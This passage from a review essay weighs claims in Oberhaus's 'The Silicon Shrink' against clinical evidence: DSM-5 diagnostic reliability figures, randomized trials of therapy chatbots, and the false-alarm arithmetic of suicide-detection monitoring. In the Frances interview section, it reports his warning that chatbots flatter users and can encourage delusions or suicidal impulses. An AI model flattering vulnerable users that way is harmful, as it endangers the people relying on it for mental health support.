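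The two works are closer on accountability. *The Limits of Computation* also quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. Oberhaus proposes explainable algorithms and clear legal responsibility to deal with roughly this problem.

The rest of Weizenbaum's objection depends more on evidence than he acknowledged. He said that computer therapy "necessarily" makes patients think of themselves as objects, but this is a prediction, and his reply to McCarthy offers no data to support it. Researchers could ask people who have used therapy chatbots how they see themselves. If their answers were much like everyone else's, he would have to rely on the harm to culture, which is much harder to measure.

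### Turkle's question

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, raised a similar objection in a commentary for *AI and Mental Health Care*, a 2025 report from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. While other contributors discussed how to bring AI into therapy responsibly, she wanted to ask first "whether AI is an appropriate therapist at all". A chatbot has no body and has never been a child or feared death, so in her view it can only perform empathy, and she calls its conversations with patients "one-on-none".

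Turkle doesn't dispute studies in which people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot. She says they measure the wrong thing, because a therapist aims to build patients' capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, not necessarily to send them home happier. A trial could therefore satisfy Oberhaus but not Turkle. But if that capacity is real, it should affect how patients get on with other people afterwards, and researchers could look for that effect. They would have to apply the same test to human therapists, some of whom might not pass.

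Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy chatbot company Woebot, takes the opposite view in the same report. She regards the bond between patient and therapist as one of several means of change, and says a chatbot can form a good enough bond. She thinks the danger lies in confusing therapy chatbots with companion apps, which sell the relationship itself. ReMind's affectionate notifications suggest that this distinction is hard to maintain when a company needs to keep its users.

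Turkle also responds to people who say there aren't enough therapists. She would spend the money going into AI on training professionals and rebuilding community spaces. Her proposal would be stronger if the same people controlled both budgets, but an investor who gave up on chatbots might put the money into something else.

She thinks children shouldn't use AI that pretends to have a relationship with them at all, which is a firmer rule than any of Oberhaus's known recommendations.

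## How the disputed claims stand against clinical evidence

Psychiatrists and their colleagues have studied the subjects of *The Silicon Shrink* extensively, and their work tests three claims that Oberhaus's reviewers mostly repeated: that psychiatric diagnosis is too unreliable to automate, that there is little evidence AI helps patients, and that monitoring people through their devices is intrusive and inaccurate. These researchers were not writing about Oberhaus, so their findings and opinions are not verdicts on his book.

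### How often psychiatrists agree

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of diagnoses for the DSM's fifth edition, in which pairs of clinicians diagnosed the same patients at eleven academic centres. Each clinician interviewed the patient separately in the usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then went through a computerised checklist of symptoms.

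The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the clinicians agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. If two psychiatrists each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients, they would be expected to agree on 58 by chance, both diagnosing it in 9 and neither diagnosing it in 49. If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

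The field trials found almost exactly this level of agreement for major depression, where kappa was 0.28. In the example, the two psychiatrists agree on 70 patients out of 100, but only 15 patients get the diagnosis from both, while another 30 get it from just one. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), kappa was 0.67. In the same imaginary clinic, 23 patients would get that diagnosis from both psychiatrists and 14 from only one.

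(An editorial in the same issue of the journal, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, has its own illustration, in which 10 per cent of patients have an illness, two colleagues agree about it 85 per cent of the time, and kappa is 0.46. If each of them diagnoses it in 10 per cent of patients, the formula gives about 0.17.)

Results for other disorders varied just as widely:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | The researchers' label |
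|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| PTSD | 0.67 | Very good |
| ADHD in children | 0.61 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good |
| Major depression | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (a proposed diagnosis) | about 0 | Unacceptable |

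These figures undercut one of the book's best-known arguments. By Oberhaus's count, PTSD allows vastly more symptom combinations than depression, yet clinicians agreed far better about PTSD. A high count evidently doesn't predict how often psychiatrists will disagree. However, the PTSD result is weakened by the fact that both trials took place at veterans' hospitals, where clinicians see the disorder all the time. Agreement on other diagnoses also varied by location. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

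A larger and more recent study, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026), changes the ranking. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases using the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55 per cent of the time. Doctors with 15 or more years of experience did not agree significantly better than newcomers, which does not support Dworkin's argument that experienced doctors see past doubtful categories.

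Of the doctors, 94 per cent recognised a case of bipolar disorder and 88 per cent a case of depression. They disagreed about one schizophrenia case, which 41 per cent diagnosed as obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37 per cent as schizophrenia. Oberhaus's line about ten psychiatrists giving eleven answers fits the schizophrenia case much better than the depression case.

Depression probably did so well here because the written case was clear, whereas real patients often have several disorders at once. Regier and colleagues describe how this lowers agreement. One clinician may diagnose a patient with depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They agree only on PTSD, though both may have noticed the same symptoms.

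Oberhaus also says that the DSM's lists never produced the agreement they were meant to. Boberg and colleagues' history partly supports him. Kappa for schizophrenia was 0.57 in a 1974 analysis, reached 0.81 in field trials of the third edition, and fell to 0.46 in trials of the fifth. However, the 0.81 came from an easier test. For a third of those patients, both clinicians rated the same interview, and the rules of the time let a more serious diagnosis rule out lesser ones. The standard for acceptable agreement has also dropped since the 1970s, when researchers called a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7. Even PTSD would have missed that threshold in the latest trials.

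Poor agreement between psychiatrists is a problem for developers who train and test software on their diagnoses, but it doesn't make automation impossible. A program trained on many psychiatrists' judgements might learn something like their average opinion, which could be steadier than any one psychiatrist's. Standardised questions may also help with some disorders. In a study of 60 people, *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers questioned each person twice with a computer's help. Agreement between the two interviews (kappa) was 0.90 for PTSD but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

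A developer could also track how patients rate their own symptoms instead of trying to diagnose them. In the field trials, adults who rated their depression twice gave fairly consistent ratings, with agreement above 0.6 on a measure similar to kappa.

The claim about unreliability is strong for depression and generalised anxiety, and weak for PTSD and dementia. Oberhaus and the DSM's own researchers hold surprisingly similar views on validity, which is a separate matter. Regier and colleagues point out that clinicians can reliably detect a fever without identifying a disease, and Oberhaus makes a similar point using flu.

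### Whether chatbots help

When the book came out in February 2025, Oberhaus could say there was very little evidence of benefit. On 27 March, the journal NEJM AI published what Dartmouth College called the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI, meaning it composes its own replies.

For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through online advertisements. All had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them a chatbot called Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could then keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

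Depression symptoms among Therabot's users fell by 51 per cent on average and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent among people at risk of eating disorders. Users spent about six hours with the app, and almost three quarters of them were getting no other treatment.

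People on the waiting list got better too, so the 51 per cent improvement was not all due to the chatbot. A reposted Medscape news story, *mental health ai chatbot rivals human* (2025), reports that after eight weeks the Therabot group had improved by 7.93 points on a depression scale and the waiting group by 4.22. If both groups started at about the same level, scores would have fallen by roughly 27 per cent without the chatbot. The difference between the groups is still substantial, but it is less than half of the headline improvement.

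Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also can't show what caused the difference. Therabot's users got advice drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy, but they also got daily attention, a reason to expect improvement, and a place to write down their troubles. Any of these might have helped. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, Torous and Cipriani (2025), psychiatrists at Harvard and Oxford respectively, say that almost anything does better than a waiting list, so a trial like this can show that a treatment is feasible but not that it works.

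They are right about therapy, but Laporte asked Oberhaus whether a chatbot is better than nothing, and a waiting list is close to the right comparison for that question. It isn't quite the same as nothing, since people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere. Therabot seems to have been better than nothing for these patients over eight weeks. But the trial can't support the statement by Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, that the results are comparable to the best cognitive therapy. The trial didn't provide a human therapist to anyone, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies.

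Staff also monitored the chatbot, so the trial didn't test unsupervised use at home. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, including medical advice. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Researchers have since tried better comparisons. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or assessments only. Both chatbots reduced depression more than assessments alone, and the therapy chatbot was not significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or wellbeing. Kuta and colleagues call for a larger, longer trial, since a pilot this small could easily miss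 a modest difference between the chatbots. For now, the pilot gives no reason to think that Oberhaus's barber would do better with a purpose-built app. It also lends some support to Laporte's idea that talking is part of the cure.

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis from November 2026, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which combines the results of ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which means a typical chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66 per cent of the comparison group. The results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Eight studies of anxiety, with 1,161 participants, showed practically no effect.

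Other recent results are mixed. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which distressed university students who used an AI platform had lower anxiety than those in face-to-face group therapy. Oberhaus asked the industry for this sort of comparison with human treatment, although group therapy isn't the same as individual therapy. But Shroff (2026) reports in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* that a chatbot for women around the time of childbirth did not help with anxiety or depression.

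Oberhaus's claim of "vanishingly little evidence" is therefore out of date for chatbots for depression. But he was writing about most psychiatric AI systems, and good results for chatbots don't show whether face-reading or message-scanning software works.

### Monitoring and false alarms

Galatzer-Levy, Aranovich and Insel (2023), who tried to build monitoring systems, make one of the best arguments for them in *Can Mental Health Care Become More Human by Becoming More Digital?* Like Oberhaus, they see diagnosis as subjective, but they conclude that psychiatry needs better measurements. Diabetics can monitor their glucose continuously, while by one estimate fewer than one in five mental health clinicians track patients' progress with a validated rating scale.

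Their example is Anna, a history teacher with depression and an opiate addiction. Before a relapse she tended to withdraw from people and sleep more. A phone can record how often she calls her friends, and a watch can record her sleep, probably better than she could remember it a week later. They hope such data could provide a warning, like a car's "check engine" light. As with Blease's arthritis software, nobody would have to define the illness before checking whether the warnings were right.

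The same three authors, however, left the start-up where they had met (presumably Mindstrong) in 2019, worried that they were building "a smoke alarm when Anna needed a fire extinguisher". Anna's later experience shows what they meant. Her watch now alerts her when her sleep is getting worse, but when she contacts her psychiatrist, she has to wait two weeks for an appointment. In the meantime she goes to online meetings of Narcotics Anonymous.

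Even software that only raises an alarm has to be accurate on new patients, and software can closely fit the data it was trained on yet fail with everyone else. There is little published evidence for a related kind of product, tools that help clinicians decide on diagnosis and treatment. A 2025 review by Kleine, Kokje and colleagues identified 84 such products for mental health care, according to the *Psychiatric Times* interview *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (Correll, 2026). Only seven had clearance from American, European or British regulators, and the reviewers found just five peer-reviewed validation studies across those seven.

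Suicide-detection software in schools faces a further difficulty, even if it is quite good. In a school with 1,000 pupils, 10 of whom are at risk, software with 90 per cent sensitivity would flag 9 of the 10. If its specificity were also 90 per cent, it would wrongly flag 99 of the 990 pupils who aren't at risk.

- It correctly flags 9 of the 10 pupils at risk.
- It wrongly flags 99 of the other 990.
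- Only 9 of its 108 alerts are right, or about 8 per cent.

The school could make the software stricter. With 99 per cent specificity and 50 per cent sensitivity, it would raise only about 15 alerts and a third of them would be right, but it would miss five of the ten pupils.

In a clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients are at risk, the original software would flag 270 people correctly and 70 wrongly, so 79 per cent of its alerts would be right. The software is the same, but at-risk patients are far more common there. This may be the best argument for Oberhaus's fear of algorithms that have "escaped the clinic".

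Galatzer-Levy and colleagues mention research that analysed social media content to detect relapses in young people with psychotic disorders. Those young people already had a diagnosis, so relapse was a known risk. By contrast, software that reads every pupil's messages has to pick out a few children from a large group.

Monitoring can still be worthwhile when only 8 per cent of alerts are correct. A flagged pupil in the example is about eight times as likely to be at risk as a pupil picked at random. Many parents would accept 99 false alarms to reach nine children if an alert led to a private conversation with a counsellor, but they might not if it led to a visit from the police.

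Greater accuracy could also make the intrusion worse if developers achieve it by collecting more data. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest analysing data on the device, which would make leaks less likely but wouldn't help a pupil who doesn't want the school to know how she feels.

### What psychiatrists want from the software

Torous and Cipriani accept that psychiatric diagnoses have well-known problems with reliability and accuracy, and they think AI might help replace them. Software could combine data on speech, sleep and movement to find new groups of patients, and researchers could then develop treatments for those groups. Oberhaus, by contrast, wants psychiatry to sort out its categories before automating them.

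This is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't justify selling products yet. The psychiatrists Torous and Cipriani note that existing rivals to the DSM have had limited impact because clinicians can't easily use them to choose a patient's treatment. Categories found by software would also have to help with that choice. Torous and Cipriani also say AI can already assess emotions from faces with surprisingly high accuracy, citing a study Torous co-wrote. Oberhaus's complaint about Ekman's photographs applies here too, since a program may label an expression correctly without detecting how the person feels, let alone whether they are ill.

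Allen Frances chaired the task force that produced the DSM's fourth edition. In an interview by Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, he says that the more he learns about chatbots, the more they fascinate and terrify him. He wants therapists to use them as assistants in treatment, with instructions that patient and therapist write together. Many patients already consult a chatbot between sessions without telling their therapist, and he thinks the secrecy makes this more dangerous.

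Frances thinks some people, including those with severe mental illness, chronic isolation, addictive tendencies or dementia, should not use chatbot therapists until the technology is much safer. He warns that chatbots flatter users and can encourage delusions or suicidal impulses. He is as worried about privacy as Oberhaus is, and points out that a court can subpoena what someone tells a chatbot.

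His plan works best for patients who have a therapist. He cites figures of a billion people who need mental health care and a million clinicians, or one clinician for every thousand people in need. Most of those people will have nobody to help write the instructions, and isolated people are among those most likely to turn to a chatbot anyway.

Christoph Correll, a psychiatrist in New York, wants AI to take over tasks and leave the decisions to clinicians. In his model, patients would talk to an avatar at home before an appointment, then check and correct its summary of their history. A second program would read their records, listen to the appointment and suggest two or three treatment options. If it lacked important information, such as whether the patient had ever been manic, it would have to ask before recommending anything.

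Correll is also chief medical officer of a company developing such a system, so he has a stake in its success. He cites work on about 40,000 patients, who did better when their clinicians had made the choices the system now suggests. The result is encouraging, but those clinicians chose without the system, and they may have followed standard guidelines more often with patients who were easier to treat. Only a trial in which some clinicians use the system and others don't could show whether it improves care.

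Much of this fits Oberhaus's requirement that a psychiatrist be able to explain every recommendation, because the system would draw on published guidelines. But Correll also hopes to predict which drug will keep a particular patient out of hospital, and concedes that such modelling is more of a "black box". Under Oberhaus's requirement, a psychiatrist couldn't act on such a prediction, even if trials showed that patients did better when psychiatrists did so.
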